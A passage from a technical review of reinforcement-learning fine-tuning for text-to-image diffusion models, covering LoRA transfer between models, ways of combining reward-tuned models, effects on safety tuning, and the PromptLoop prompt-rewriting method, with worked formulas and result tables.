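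Even the first claim can fail. The reward mixture that raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score in Sun and colleagues' experiments lowered FLUX.1 Dev's.

Still, repeating the run is more practical with reinforcement learning than with most kinds of fine-tuning. Researchers usually justify transferring weights on the grounds that the original training images may be private or lost. A reinforcement-learning run needs only prompts and a reward function, which the developer normally still has, so the main obstacle is computing time, which grows with model size. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight H20 GPUs, AdaScope cut the time DDPO needed to reach an aesthetic score of 7 from 12.3 hours to 5.2.

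### What ties an update to its model

A LoRA's product $BA$ must be the same size as the matrix it is added to. The layers that process the prompt take text vectors of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 2,048 in SDXL, because SDXL adds a second, larger text encoder. The architecture can differ too. *Efficient Diffusion Models* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as U-Nets, which shrink the image and enlarge it again, and Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 as transformers. Many layers in one design have no counterpart in the other.

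A correction learned on one model may not work on another, even if the tensor shapes match. Each autoencoder encodes images differently, so the same latent can decode to different pictures in two models. The noise schedules may also differ, and a correction learned at one noise level may be wrong at another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts noise while FLUX.1 Dev predicts a velocity, so the same change to the output would have a different effect on the image.

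The least obvious tie is to the values of the surrounding weights. Take a small network that computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$, where $\phi$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix $P$ changes the weights but not the result:

$$W_2P^{\top}\phi(PW_1x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$$

An update trained for $W_1$ would now change the wrong units, although it still has the right dimensions. Two networks trained from different random starts don't order their units the same way. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so its units should mostly keep their roles.

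In *LoRA-X*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) estimated how hard it would be to move an adapter (a small add-on such as a LoRA) from one model to another by comparing the directions in which the two models' weight matrices act. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difficulty was below 0.5 within the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family and within the SDXL family, and higher between the two families. They say that transferring adapters across architecture families without training remains a challenge.

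### Running the old model beside the new one

*X-Adapter* (Ran, Cun and colleagues, 2023) avoids the mismatch by keeping the LoRA on its original model. It runs a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the LoRA attached, beside SDXL. Small trained networks translate the old model's internal features into SDXL's format and add them to SDXL's own. Training these networks took two passes over 300,000 images. It has to be done only once for each pair of models, and the networks then work with many different add-ons.

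The old model runs alone for the first 20% of the denoising steps. The program then decodes the old model's latent into an image and encodes that image with SDXL's autoencoder, because the two models use different latent codes. Both models run for the remaining steps.

In a user study with style LoRAs, people rated X-Adapter's results 4.38 out of 5 for quality and 4.14 for fidelity to the style. A simpler method, in which SDXL partly re-noises and redraws the old model's image, scored 3.92 and 3.45. X-Adapter's main drawback is speed. Farhadzadeh and colleagues measured 17.1 seconds for it, compared with 3.7 seconds for an adapter added directly to SDXL.

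Running the old model for the early denoising steps might help transfer counting ability, since those steps largely determine how many objects appear. Ran and colleagues tested styles and spatial controls, but not counting.

### Projecting the weights onto a descendant

LoRA-X does move the weights, and needs no training on the target model. It relies on the singular value decomposition, $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, which splits a matrix into input directions $V$, output directions $U$ and strengths $\Sigma$. Fine-tuning on the source model changes only the largest strengths. To move the resulting update $\Delta W_s$, the program projects it onto the directions of the target's matrix:

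$$\Delta W_t=U_tU_t^{\top}\,\Delta W_s\,V_tV_t^{\top}$$

If the target's matrix is square and has full rank, $U_tU_t^{\top}$ and $V_tV_t^{\top}$ are identity matrices, so the formula copies the update unchanged. The projection can remove part of the update only when the matrix is non-square or lacks full rank. The method therefore depends heavily on its other part, which selects layers similar enough to receive the update.

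Farhadzadeh and colleagues used projection to move a style adapter from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a pruned version of the same model. The moved adapter scored 0.307 on HPSv2, slightly above the 0.296 of an adapter trained directly on the pruned model. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA moved the same way scored 0.247, 22% below a LoRA trained directly on the pruned model.

However, HPSv2 is a poor measure of whether a style survived. In the same team's next paper, SDXL scored 0.244 with an origami-style LoRA and 0.259 without it, so losing the style completely would have raised the score.

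In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) introduced ProLoRA, which moves ordinary LoRAs between models. Unlike LoRA-X, it also projects the part of the update that lies outside the source matrix's main directions. In a better test than the previous paper's, they trained LoRAs to draw particular subjects, such as one specific dog, and moved them from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. DINOv2 and CLIP-I measure how closely the pictures resemble the subject. The share of the gain kept is the transferred LoRA's improvement over SSD-1B without a LoRA, divided by the improvement from training a LoRA directly on SSD-1B.

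| LoRA on SSD-1B | DINOv2 | Share kept | CLIP-I | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | – | 0.521 | – |
| Copied from SDXL | 0.475 | 66% | 0.719 | 88% |
| Moved with ProLoRA | 0.501 | 80% | 0.737 | 96% |
| Trained on SSD-1B | 0.539 | 100% | 0.745 | 100% |

Copying the weights directly into matching layers kept most of the effect, and ProLoRA recovered part of the rest. But copying scored higher on prompt match, at 0.300 against 0.287 for ProLoRA.

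A LoRA doesn't always transfer better to a model with the same architecture. For a blue-fire style in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, the distance between the styles of the transferred and directly trained LoRAs was 0.0061 on a fine-tuned model with unchanged architecture but only 0.0025 on a pruned one. The SDXL results went the other way, with 0.0013 on a fine-tuned model with unchanged architecture and 0.0207 on the pruned SSD-1B. How much the weights have changed since the two models separated probably matters as well.

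### Distilled few-step versions

A distilled model imitates the original model in far fewer denoising steps. Its weights and sampling schedule both differ from the original's, so a LoRA trained on the original has to work despite both changes.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved the origami LoRA from SDXL to a four-step version of the same model. The sample images keep the folded-paper look, but the diversity score fell from 0.346 to 0.307. Their similarity score is a poor test of whether the style survived, because the two models' images scored 0.920 with the LoRAs and 0.910 without any.

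Results on video are less encouraging. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models*, attribute the failures to interference between the distillation and LoRA updates. Distillation mostly changes a few important groups of directions, which the LoRA also changes, so the two updates can reinforce each other too strongly or cancel out.

Their remedy, CASA, needs no training or data. In the less important groups, it subtracts the distillation's change so that the LoRA acts as it did on the original model. In the important groups, where the two updates overlap strongly and agree, it keeps the larger update instead of adding the two. On a small distilled model, CASA raised style similarity to the original model's videos from 78.4% with plain copying to 81.5% for one LoRA, and from 68.2% to 70.3% for another. ProLoRA reached only 60.2%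 and 52.3%, far below plain copying, so its success on images did not carry over. There is no score for the distilled model without a LoRA, so we can't calculate what share of the style survived.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, did include that baseline. They moved public style, action and camera-motion LoRAs from a 40-step video model to its four-step version and computed

$$\text{retained effect}=\frac{S^{\text{target}}_{\text{with}}-S^{\text{target}}_{\text{without}}}{S^{\text{source}}_{\text{with}}-S^{\text{source}}_{\text{without}}},$$

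where $S$ measures the style or movement that the LoRA is supposed to add. A value of 1 means the full effect survived, and a negative value means the LoRA pushed the score the wrong way. Their method, DART, aligns the LoRA with the distilled model, splits it into small pieces, measures how the model responds to each piece at its own four steps, and sets the strength of each piece accordingly. The results are averages over six LoRAs, with 88 videos each.

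| LoRA on the four-step model | Retained effect | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.924 |
| Attached directly | −0.46 | 0.903 |
| Attached at 75% strength | 0.12 | 0.901 |
| CASA | −0.61 | 0.892 |
| DART | 0.13 | 0.923 |

Reducing the LoRA's strength to 75% retained almost as much of the effect as DART did. DART had better video quality, but one LoRA accounts for all of its average quality gain over direct attachment. Only three of the six LoRAs had a positive effect after conversion. For the other three, DART set the strength of every piece close to zero, which effectively switched the LoRA off.

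Li and colleagues also found that the six LoRAs' weights aligned almost equally well with the target, yet the effect retained by direct attachment ranged from −1.27 to 0.34. Comparing weights, as with the transfer cost in *LoRA-X*, can therefore rule out some transfers but can't confirm that one worked.

### Moving weights trained by reinforcement learning

None of the transfer experiments in these papers used weights trained by reinforcement learning. The adapters in those experiments add a style, a subject, a movement, or the ability to sample in fewer steps.

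Skills learned through reinforcement learning could be harder to transfer than styles. Slightly distorted origami still looks like origami, but a picture with five apples is wrong if the prompt asked for four. But a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small update might conflict less with a descendant model's other changes. These experiments support neither possibility.

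In the missing experiment, a developer would take the LoRA that raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, attach it to a fine-tuned descendant with the same layer shapes, and score the descendant with and without it. If the LoRA raised the descendant's score from 0.60 to 0.84, for example, it would have kept 0.24 of the original 0.32 gain, or 75%. The test also needs a held-out quality metric, as tests on new prompts do. Repeating the test on a distilled version would show whether the poor results on video also apply to the skills GenEval measures.

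Lee and Ye's complaint is therefore right about unrelated architectures, though it applies equally to weights from any other kind of fine-tuning. These papers do not test whether it holds for close descendants of the base model.

### Changing the sampling settings

Changing the sampling settings doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still change how much of the gain appears in the images. The best evidence is on the number of steps. Flow-GRPO trained with 10 steps and kept its gains at 40, so at least that increase is safe for that model. The result doesn't show what happens with fewer steps than were used in training.

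Switching between random and deterministic sampling may not preserve the gains. Flow-GRPO's two samplers match in theory only if the network's noise estimate is still right for the images the fine-tuned model produces, and Zheng and colleagues argue that policy gradients don't ensure this. The deterministic sample images mentioned earlier are encouraging, but a full comparison of scores would be stronger evidence.

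The effect of guidance can be worked out from its formula. If fine-tuning changes the prompted noise estimate by $\Delta_c$ and the captionless one by $\Delta_0$, then at guidance weight $w$ the guided estimate changes by

$$w\,\Delta_c+(1-w)\,\Delta_0=\Delta_0+w\,(\Delta_c-\Delta_0).$$

A change that affects both estimates equally, such as a general drift towards cartoons, has the same size at every guidance weight $w$, while the part that depends on the prompt grows with $w$. Black and colleagues trained at a weight of 5, but Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5, according to Ma and colleagues. Keeping the default would make the prompt-dependent part of the change 50% larger at each step, for the same noisy image. That could strengthen the trained skill or push it too far, and Black and colleagues did not measure which. The same uncertainty applies to DiffusionNFT, which trains without guidance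 that a user might switch back on.

There is even less evidence on whether the gains carry over to other resolutions. Black et al. and He et al. generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels. At 1,024 by 1,024, the network processes four times as many latent positions, and a model that learned to arrange nine objects at the lower resolution might repeat or misplace them at the higher one.

Filling these gaps takes little compute because the tests need no training. A developer can change one setting at a time and score both the tuned and untuned models, since the untuned model's score will change too. Testing six settings on both models takes about 27,000 images, with four images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts.

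## Combining the fine-tuned model with other alignment methods

A developer usually wants several improvements in one model. A poster generator, for example, should spell correctly, draw the right number of objects and make attractive pictures, without producing unsafe ones. The developer can train on all the rewards at once or one after another, merge separately trained LoRAs, or run several tuned models together during sampling. These options differ in how much of each improvement they preserve.

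### Why separate gains do not simply add

KL-penalised training aims to multiply each finished image's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as derived earlier. During denoising the image isn't finished, so the model has to steer according to where each noisy image is likely to end up. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, show that the ideal fine-tuned model differs from the base model by a correction proportional to

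$$u(x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\right].$$

The average covers all the finished images $x_0$ that the base model might produce from the noisy image $x_t$. For two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, the joint objective requires the gradient of

$$\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_1/\beta}\,e^{r_2/\beta}\mid x_t\right],$$

but adding the corrections from two separate runs gives the gradient of

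$$\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_1/\beta}\mid x_t\right]+\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_2/\beta}\mid x_t\right].$$

The two expressions agree if the exponentiated rewards are uncorrelated across the possible images, but otherwise they generally differ.

Suppose a noisy image can turn into only two pictures, A with probability $p=0.2$ and B with probability 0.8. The first exponentiated reward is 4 for A and 1 for B, and the second is 1 for A and 4 for B. Their product is 4 for both pictures, so the joint objective is indifferent and its gradient is 0. The separate corrections, per unit of $p$, are

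$$\frac{d}{dp}\log(1+3p)=\frac{3}{1.6}=1.88,\qquad \frac{d}{dp}\log(4-3p)=-\frac{3}{3.4}=-0.88.$$

The corrections sum to 0.99, which pushes the image towards A for no good reason. At $p=0.8$, the sum would push it just as hard towards B. Averaging the corrections instead of adding them halves the push but doesn't remove it.

The error is smaller late in denoising, when $p$ is close to 0 or 1 and small changes to the latent hardly affect $p$. It is also smaller when the KL penalty is strong. For example, if the exponentiated rewards were 1.1 and 1 instead of 4 and 1, the unwanted push would fall from 53% of the first reward's correction to 6%. Cheng and colleagues likewise warn that combining corrections might fail when the penalty is very weak.

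Merging weights introduces another error, because a network's output isn't linear in its weights. Suppose one LoRA changes the first of two layers by $\Delta_1$ and another changes the second by $\Delta_2$. Even with no non-linear function between the layers, the merged network computes

$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1)=W_2W_1+W_2\Delta_1+\Delta_2W_1+\Delta_2\Delta_1.$$

Neither training run included the last term. It is negligible if the updates are small, but neither run controls its effect on the image.

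### Several rewards in one run

Training on a weighted sum of rewards avoids both errors because the algorithm optimises the combined goal directly. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained this way with Flow-GRPO, using separate rewards for aesthetics and fit with the prompt, and reports improvements in both. Mixtures also did better in the experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Ban and colleagues described earlier.

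Each reward's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight in the sum. Suppose that, within a group of images, text accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a preference score has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal weights, text accuracy accounts for 99.9% of the variance in the sum, so the preference score hardly affects the advantages.

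Summing rewards can also hide how much better one image is than another. *ReCAST* (2026) cites a finding from GDPO, another multi-reward method, that adding rewards before GRPO's normalisation makes the advantages nearly identical. For example, if two images are scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1, their totals are 0 and 1 when the better image wins on one reward and both score 0 on the other, and 0 and 2 when it wins on both. GRPO's normalisation turns both pairs of totals into advantages of −1 and 1.

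GDPO normalises the rewards separately before adding them, so the second group's advantages become −2 and 2. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) also computes advantages separately for each reward and reports more balanced results. *ReCAST* gives each reward its own set of weights across the denoising steps. However, separate normalisation magnifies small differences between nearly tied scores in every reward.

He and colleagues compared GARDO with training on a weighted sum of text accuracy (0.8), the aesthetic score (0.1) and ImageReward (0.1), without a KL penalty. The model learned to render text much more slowly with the weighted sum, which they attribute to conflict between the rewards. The comparison covers only text accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra rewards protected image quality, which is their purpose.

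*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on GenEval, PickScore and text accuracy, separately and together. In one joint run, each image received only the reward for its prompt's dataset. In the other, images for GenEval and text prompts received the average of their own reward and PickScore. For each reward, the percentages show how much of the gain from training on it alone each combination kept.

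| Model | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| GenEval only | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 |
| PickScore only | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 |
| Text only | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 |
| Joint run, one reward per prompt | 0.91 (92%) | 22.07 (18%) | 0.942 (102%) |
| Joint run, averaged rewards | 0.67 (−4%) | 21.83 (3%) | 0.641 (12%) |
| LoRAs merged once | 0.79 (44%) | 22.28 (31%) | 0.805 (61%) |
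| LoRAs merged in four rounds | 0.90 (88%) | 22.55 (49%) | 0.923 (97%) |

The first joint run kept nearly all of the GenEval and text gains but lost most of the PickScore gain. The second barely improved at all. On FLUX.1 Dev, training with the same averaged rewards kept 91% of the GenEval gain and 95% of the text gain, so averaging doesn't always fail, but it kept only 7% of the PickScore gain. All four joint runs kept less than a fifth of the PickScore gain.

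Ba and colleagues found a similar imbalance between rewards when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with reward gradients. Training on HP alone, one of the two preference models they used, raised the HP score of 90.3% of images. When they gave equal weights to HP, HPS, CLIP and ICT, the figure fell to 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from no change. HPS scores still rose for 83.0% of images, compared with 88.3% when HPS was the only reward.

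An alternative method sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, it generates 50 images and keeps those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other image scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the front using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total distance. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of reward hacking. When it finds them, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. By the end of training, only the ICT and HP rewards remained.

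With this method, 48.0% of images beat the untuned model on both ICT and HP. Training on HP alone reached 36.2%, which was higher than the best of four weighted sums (29.5%). All the weighted sums included CLIP and HPS, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the Pareto targets and how much came from dropping those two rewards.

Human raters preferred the Pareto-guided model to the untuned one in 76% of comparisons and to a weighted sum in 80%, so the weighted sum may not have improved the pictures at all. But Ba and colleagues' seven published win rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 93, which suggests the sample was smaller than the study's 300 prompts imply. If there were only 93 comparisons, the Pareto-guided model's 61% win rate over the model trained on HP alone would be barely distinguishable from a tie.

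Some methods change the weighting during training. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) trains the diffusion model together with a language model that reasons about the prompt, and uses a schedule to shift emphasis between rewards. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) shifts weight from easy compositions to harder ones. If a schedule reduces a reward's weight to zero, the rest of the run can undo what the model learned from that reward, as a separate second run can.

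### One run after another

In theory, training on a second reward needn't undo the first. If the first run reaches its ideal distribution, $p_1\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_1/\beta_1}$, and the second run measures its KL penalty from $p_1$, the ideal result is

$$p_2\propto p_1\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_1/\beta_1+r_2/\beta_2}.$$

If a second fine-tuning run penalises divergence from the first run's model, it has the same optimum as joint training on suitably weighted rewards, and the order of the runs doesn't matter. If it penalises divergence from the original base model instead, the optimum is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}$, which doesn't depend on the first run.

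This mistake is easy to make with LoRA, because training code can get the reference model by switching off the added weights. If it also switches off the first run's LoRA, the penalty pulls the model back towards its untuned state. Merging the first LoRA into the base weights before the second run prevents this.

Chen and colleagues' later rounds of training show how much a model forgets even with the right reference. They folded the three merged LoRAs into the base model, used the result as the new reference, and trained it further on one reward at a time for 1,200 to 1,400 steps.

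| Further training | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LoRAs merged once) | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| GenEval | 0.92 | 22.10 | 0.802 |
| PickScore | 0.79 | 23.21 | 0.793 |
| Text | 0.74 | 21.99 | 0.945 |

The text run erased 45% of the earlier GenEval gain and 59% of the PickScore gain. The GenEval drop of 0.05 is close to what chance could produce with 553 test prompts, but on FLUX.1 Dev the text run erased even more, 60% of the GenEval gain and 78% of the PickScore gain. Further training on PickScore did little harm to the other two skills on either model, so for these three rewards it makes sense to train on PickScore last.

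The model may forget its earlier skill because the program computes the KL penalty only on images for the current training prompts. A text run uses prompts for signs with words on them, so the penalty doesn't directly protect the model's ability to draw the right number of giraffes. The developer could include some of the first run's prompts in the second run and apply only the KL penalty to them. This would make the second run take more computation but would protect the old skill on those prompts.

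### Merging separately trained LoRAs

Merging takes a weighted average of the changes that separate runs made to the weights:

$$W_{\mathrm{merged}}=W+\sum_i\mu_i\,B_iA_i,\qquad \sum_i\mu_i=1.$$

The developer can choose the weights $\mu_i$ after training, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. The merge should average the products $B_iA_i$. Averaging the matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ separately and then multiplying would add cross terms such as $B_1A_2$, which come from neither run.

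*Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tuned a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters separately on two aesthetic reward models. Interpolating between the weights of the two tuned models gave better trade-offs than training on mixtures of the rewards. Two aesthetic rewards probably conflict less than most pairs of rewards. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) merged a model tuned for aesthetics with one tuned for small file size, and the merged model had the best average of the two scores.

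Chen and colleagues' single merge kept only 31% to 61% of the gains each LoRA achieved separately, mostly because merging diluted them. It combined three LoRAs at one-third strength each. If their effects had added linearly, the gain on each score would have been a third of the sum of the three LoRAs' separate effects on that score, including side effects from the two LoRAs trained for other scores.

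| Gain over the untuned model | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.167 |
| Measured after one merge | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.204 |

The measured gains are close to the predicted gains, and the same calculation is about as accurate for FLUX.1 Dev. The LoRAs therefore interfered with each other much less than the low percentages suggest.

Chen and colleagues' method, MapReduce LoRA, makes up for the dilution by repeatedly training a LoRA for each reward and merging the LoRAs into the base model. Each round starts from the merged model. Four rounds took 20,200 training steps, compared with 10,200 for the original three LoRAs, so part of the improvement could come from longer training. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of steps, merging more often also helped. Ten merges instead of one raised GenEval by 12%, text accuracy by 11% and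 PickScore by 1.6%, though four merges gave most of the benefit.

The paper also gives a proof that repeated merging converges to the joint optimum, but the proof is only reliable for short rounds. If every run trained until it reached its own optimum, merging would give the average of those optima, no matter how much that lowered one of the rewards.

Merging also reduces reward hacking. On FLUX.1 Dev, training on PickScore without a KL penalty lowered VILA, a held-out aesthetic score, from 6.63 to 5.51. After four rounds of merging with the other LoRAs, VILA was 6.57 and the model retained 61% of its PickScore gain. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, all three held-out scores rose. With five rewards instead of three, reaching similar scores took about 1.66 times as many steps.

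Chen and colleagues also combined the merged model with another alignment method. For each reward, they trained a new token, a made-up word added to the end of the prompt, to reproduce the effect of that reward's LoRA. Adding tokens raised the merged model's PickScore by 0.23, almost as much as the 0.27 that the PickScore token added to the untuned model's score. On GenEval, the gain was 0.08 for the untuned model but only 0.02 for the merged model, perhaps because the merged model already scored 0.90 and had less room to improve.

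Token order also affected the results. On the untuned model, the GenEval score was 0.77 with the GenEval token before the PickScore token and 0.74 with the order reversed. Control through tokens was much less stable on FLUX.1 Dev, which processes text and image together.

### Mixing models during sampling

Diffusion Blend runs every tuned model on the same noisy image and averages their predictions instead of their weights. This avoids the error that arises because a model's output is not linear in its weights, but the error in the corrections remains. Sampling time also grows with the number of models.

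A version that needs less compute picks one LoRA at random for each denoising step, with probabilities equal to the chosen weights. If the steps are small enough, the random choices average out and the distribution of images is the same in theory.

Cheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 25 prompts about colours and tested it on 1,000 new combinations of colours and objects. The rewards were ImageReward and a rescaled VILA score, each weighted one half in the combinations. The percentages again show the share of the separate gain that remained.

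| Model | ImageReward | VILA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| ImageReward only | 0.41 | −0.17 | 5.5 |
| VILA only | −0.19 | 0.47 | 5.5 |
| Joint training | 0.34 (89%) | 0.14 (46%) | 5.5 |
| Averaged predictions | 0.27 (78%) | 0.21 (57%) | 11.1 |
| Random LoRA at each step | 0.31 (84%) | 0.14 (46%) | 5.6 |
| Merged weights | −0.12 (16%) | −0.04 (16%) | 5.5 |

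Averaging the predictions matched joint training on the average of the two rewards, without a new training run for each choice of reward weights. Picking LoRAs at random came close and took hardly any extra time. Merging did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If the gains had combined linearly, merging would have raised ImageReward by 0.33 and VILA by 0.29, but it raised each by only 0.10. The base models and training methods differ too much between the two sets of experiments to tell why, so a developer should test a merge before relying on it.

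All these scores come from the training rewards, so they don't measure other aspects of image quality. Cheng and colleagues also report that averaging predictions did better than merging for two rewards that are harder to reconcile, one favouring small files and the other fine detail.

The same technique can adjust the strength of a single tuned model. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, mix the tuned model's velocity with the reference model's:

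$$v=(1-w)\,v_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\,v_\theta.$$

If training has reached its optimum, the final images should follow

$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-w}\,p_\theta^{\,w}\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{wr/\beta},$$

which is the result of training with a penalty of $\beta/w$. A weight below 1 keeps the model closer to the reference, and a weight above 1 goes further than the fine-tuning did.

Jin and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to changing $\beta$, but the two match exactly only for finished images. In the example with pictures A and B, with only the first reward and $p=0.5$, doubling the correction gives 2.4, while halving $\beta$ would give 1.76. Small errors like this may not matter much in practice. When Cheng and colleagues tested the same formula, the average reward closely followed that of models they had retrained with different penalties.

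A larger $w$ also makes reward hacking more likely, because it weakens the effective penalty. In the made-up example from the section on reward hacking, the true reward was 0.75 at $\beta=0.05$ but 0.38 at $\beta=0.02$. Setting $w=2.5$ on the first model would aim for the second model's distribution. A developer who offers users a strength slider should therefore check held-out metrics at its highest setting.

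### Models already tuned on preferences or for safety

Reinforcement learning on a preference-tuned model is sequential training. Direct preference optimisation aims for the same kind of distribution as KL-penalised training, with a reward implied by the preference pairs. In theory, the second stage should keep the first stage's gain if the preference-tuned model is the reference for the KL penalty. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 tuned their large models on preferences, so some reinforcement-learning runs may already build on such tuning. Measuring how much of the preference tuning survives also requires the checkpoint from before it.

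Further fine-tuning is riskier when a model has been tuned for safety, because losing even a small part of that effect could matter. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to suppress an unsafe kind of image, which now appears once in 100,000 attempts for some prompt. If a new reward happens to score it 0.5 higher than the alternatives, ideal training with $\beta=0.1$ would multiply its odds by 148, making it appear about once in 700 images. With $\beta=0.05$, it would appear in 18% of them. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding unsafe content, since a preference model may favour realistic skin or dramatic scenes.

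Suppressed concepts could also return even if the reward does not favour them. If safety tuning taught the model to avoid a concept but left its ability to draw it largely intact, a small change to the same weights might bring the concept back. The KL penalty gives little protection against this unless some training prompts test the suppressed concept.

Merging a safety LoRA and a reward LoRA with equal weights applies the safety update at half strength, which may not reliably suppress the targeted concept. Mixing models during sampling can reintroduce that concept if one of them never had the safety tuning. A developer who uses Jin and colleagues' method with a weight below 1 should therefore use the safety-tuned model as the reference.

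These risks follow from the mechanism, but the published scores from the experiments above measure only reward, image quality and fit with the prompt, not unsafe output. Until someone tests these risks directly, a developer should repeat the full safety evaluation after every further run, merge or change in sampling weights. A separate classifier that checks finished images is a useful second safeguard, since changes to the generator's weights don't alter it.

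### How to test a combination

To find out whether two improvements combine, the developer can follow these steps:

1. Choose a score for each goal, plus held-out metrics for image quality and safety, and fix the test prompts and seeds.
2. Score the untuned model, then a model tuned for each goal alone.
3. Train on the first goal and then the second, and repeat in the opposite order. Score any joint, merged or blended version as well.
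4. For each goal, calculate the share of the separate gain that survives, as in the tables above.
5. Train each single-goal model for as many steps as the combination used in total, to separate the effect of combining from the effect of longer training.

Suppose the untuned model scores 0.50 on counting and 0.60 on text, and separate training raises each score to 0.90. The two orders might then give these results:

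| Order | Counting | Share kept | Text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, then text | 0.70 | 50% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Text, then counting | 0.90 | 100% | 0.84 | 80% |

Here the developer should train on text first. The report should give each share separately, because an average of 75% for the first order would hide the loss of half the counting gain.

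## Changing the prompt or the sampling instead of the weights

A developer can also leave the diffusion model's weights unchanged and use a reward to guide the choice of prompt or random noise, since changing either one changes the image. Lee and Ye take this approach with PromptLoop, which they present as a way to avoid all three difficulties of weight tuning.

### How PromptLoop works

PromptLoop's policy is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The diffusion model stays frozen. For one training image of the prompt "Fantasy castle on a hilltop", the procedure is:

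1. The program draws random noise and picks two denoising steps at random.
2. The diffusion model denoises with the user's prompt until it reaches the earlier of these steps.
3. The program estimates the finished picture from the noisy latent and shrinks it to 256 by 256 pixels.
4. The vision-language model receives this blurry picture, the user's prompt, the latest version of the prompt, the step number and the name of the reward. It then writes a new prompt.
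5. Denoising continues with the new prompt. At the other chosen step, the vision-language model rewrites the prompt again.
6. The reward function scores the finished picture against the user's original prompt.

The estimate of the finished picture comes from the noising formula, solved for the clean image, with the network's noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the true noise:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

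The program makes eight images per prompt, and GRPO raises the probability of the rewrites that produced the higher-scoring images. Training updates only a LoRA on the vision-language model. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so Lee and Ye could also train policies on file size.

| | Weight training (DDPO) | PromptLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The diffusion model | The vision-language model |
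| State | Prompt, step number, noisy image | The same, plus the latest rewritten prompt |
| Action | The next, less noisy image | A new prompt |
| Decisions per image | One per denoising step | Two in training, five in use |

Lee and Ye call the two approaches structurally equivalent. The decision processes do have the same form, but weight training can change the output much more. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it can adjust the distribution of a latent with 16,384 numbers at every step. PromptLoop can only choose among images that the frozen model already produces for some sequence of prompts, so it can't correct a model that miscounts giraffes however the prompt is worded.

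When a user generates an image, PromptLoop rewrites the prompt for five evenly spaced denoising steps. The policy receives a blank placeholder instead of the image it is steering, so it can write all five prompts before denoising begins. The "latent feedback" in the paper's title is therefore used in training but not in ordinary use.

Lee and Ye added the components one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the training reward.

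| Version | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.082 | 0.2678 |
| Untrained policy | −0.232 | 0.2617 |
| Policy trained with GRPO | 0.434 | 0.2684 |
| Five rewrites per image | 0.491 | 0.2690 |
| Pictures shown during training | 0.632 | 0.2701 |

Without training, the policy made the images worse, so asking a language model to improve the prompt isn't enough. Training it with GRPO, without repeated rewrites or pictures, produced 64% of the final gain. Adding pictures during training contributed another quarter, which is surprising because the policy doesn't receive them at inference. They may teach the policy what this diffusion model has usually settled by each step, but the ablation doesn't test that.

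### Transfer to other diffusion models

Lee and Ye trained one policy with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another with SDXL, then used each policy with the other model. The share of the gain kept after the swap is the gain from the borrowed policy divided by the gain from the model's own policy.

| Diffusion model | No policy | Own policy | Borrowed policy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.7244 | 1.0948 | 1.0859 | 98% |
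| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.0816 | 0.6320 | 0.4546 | 68% |

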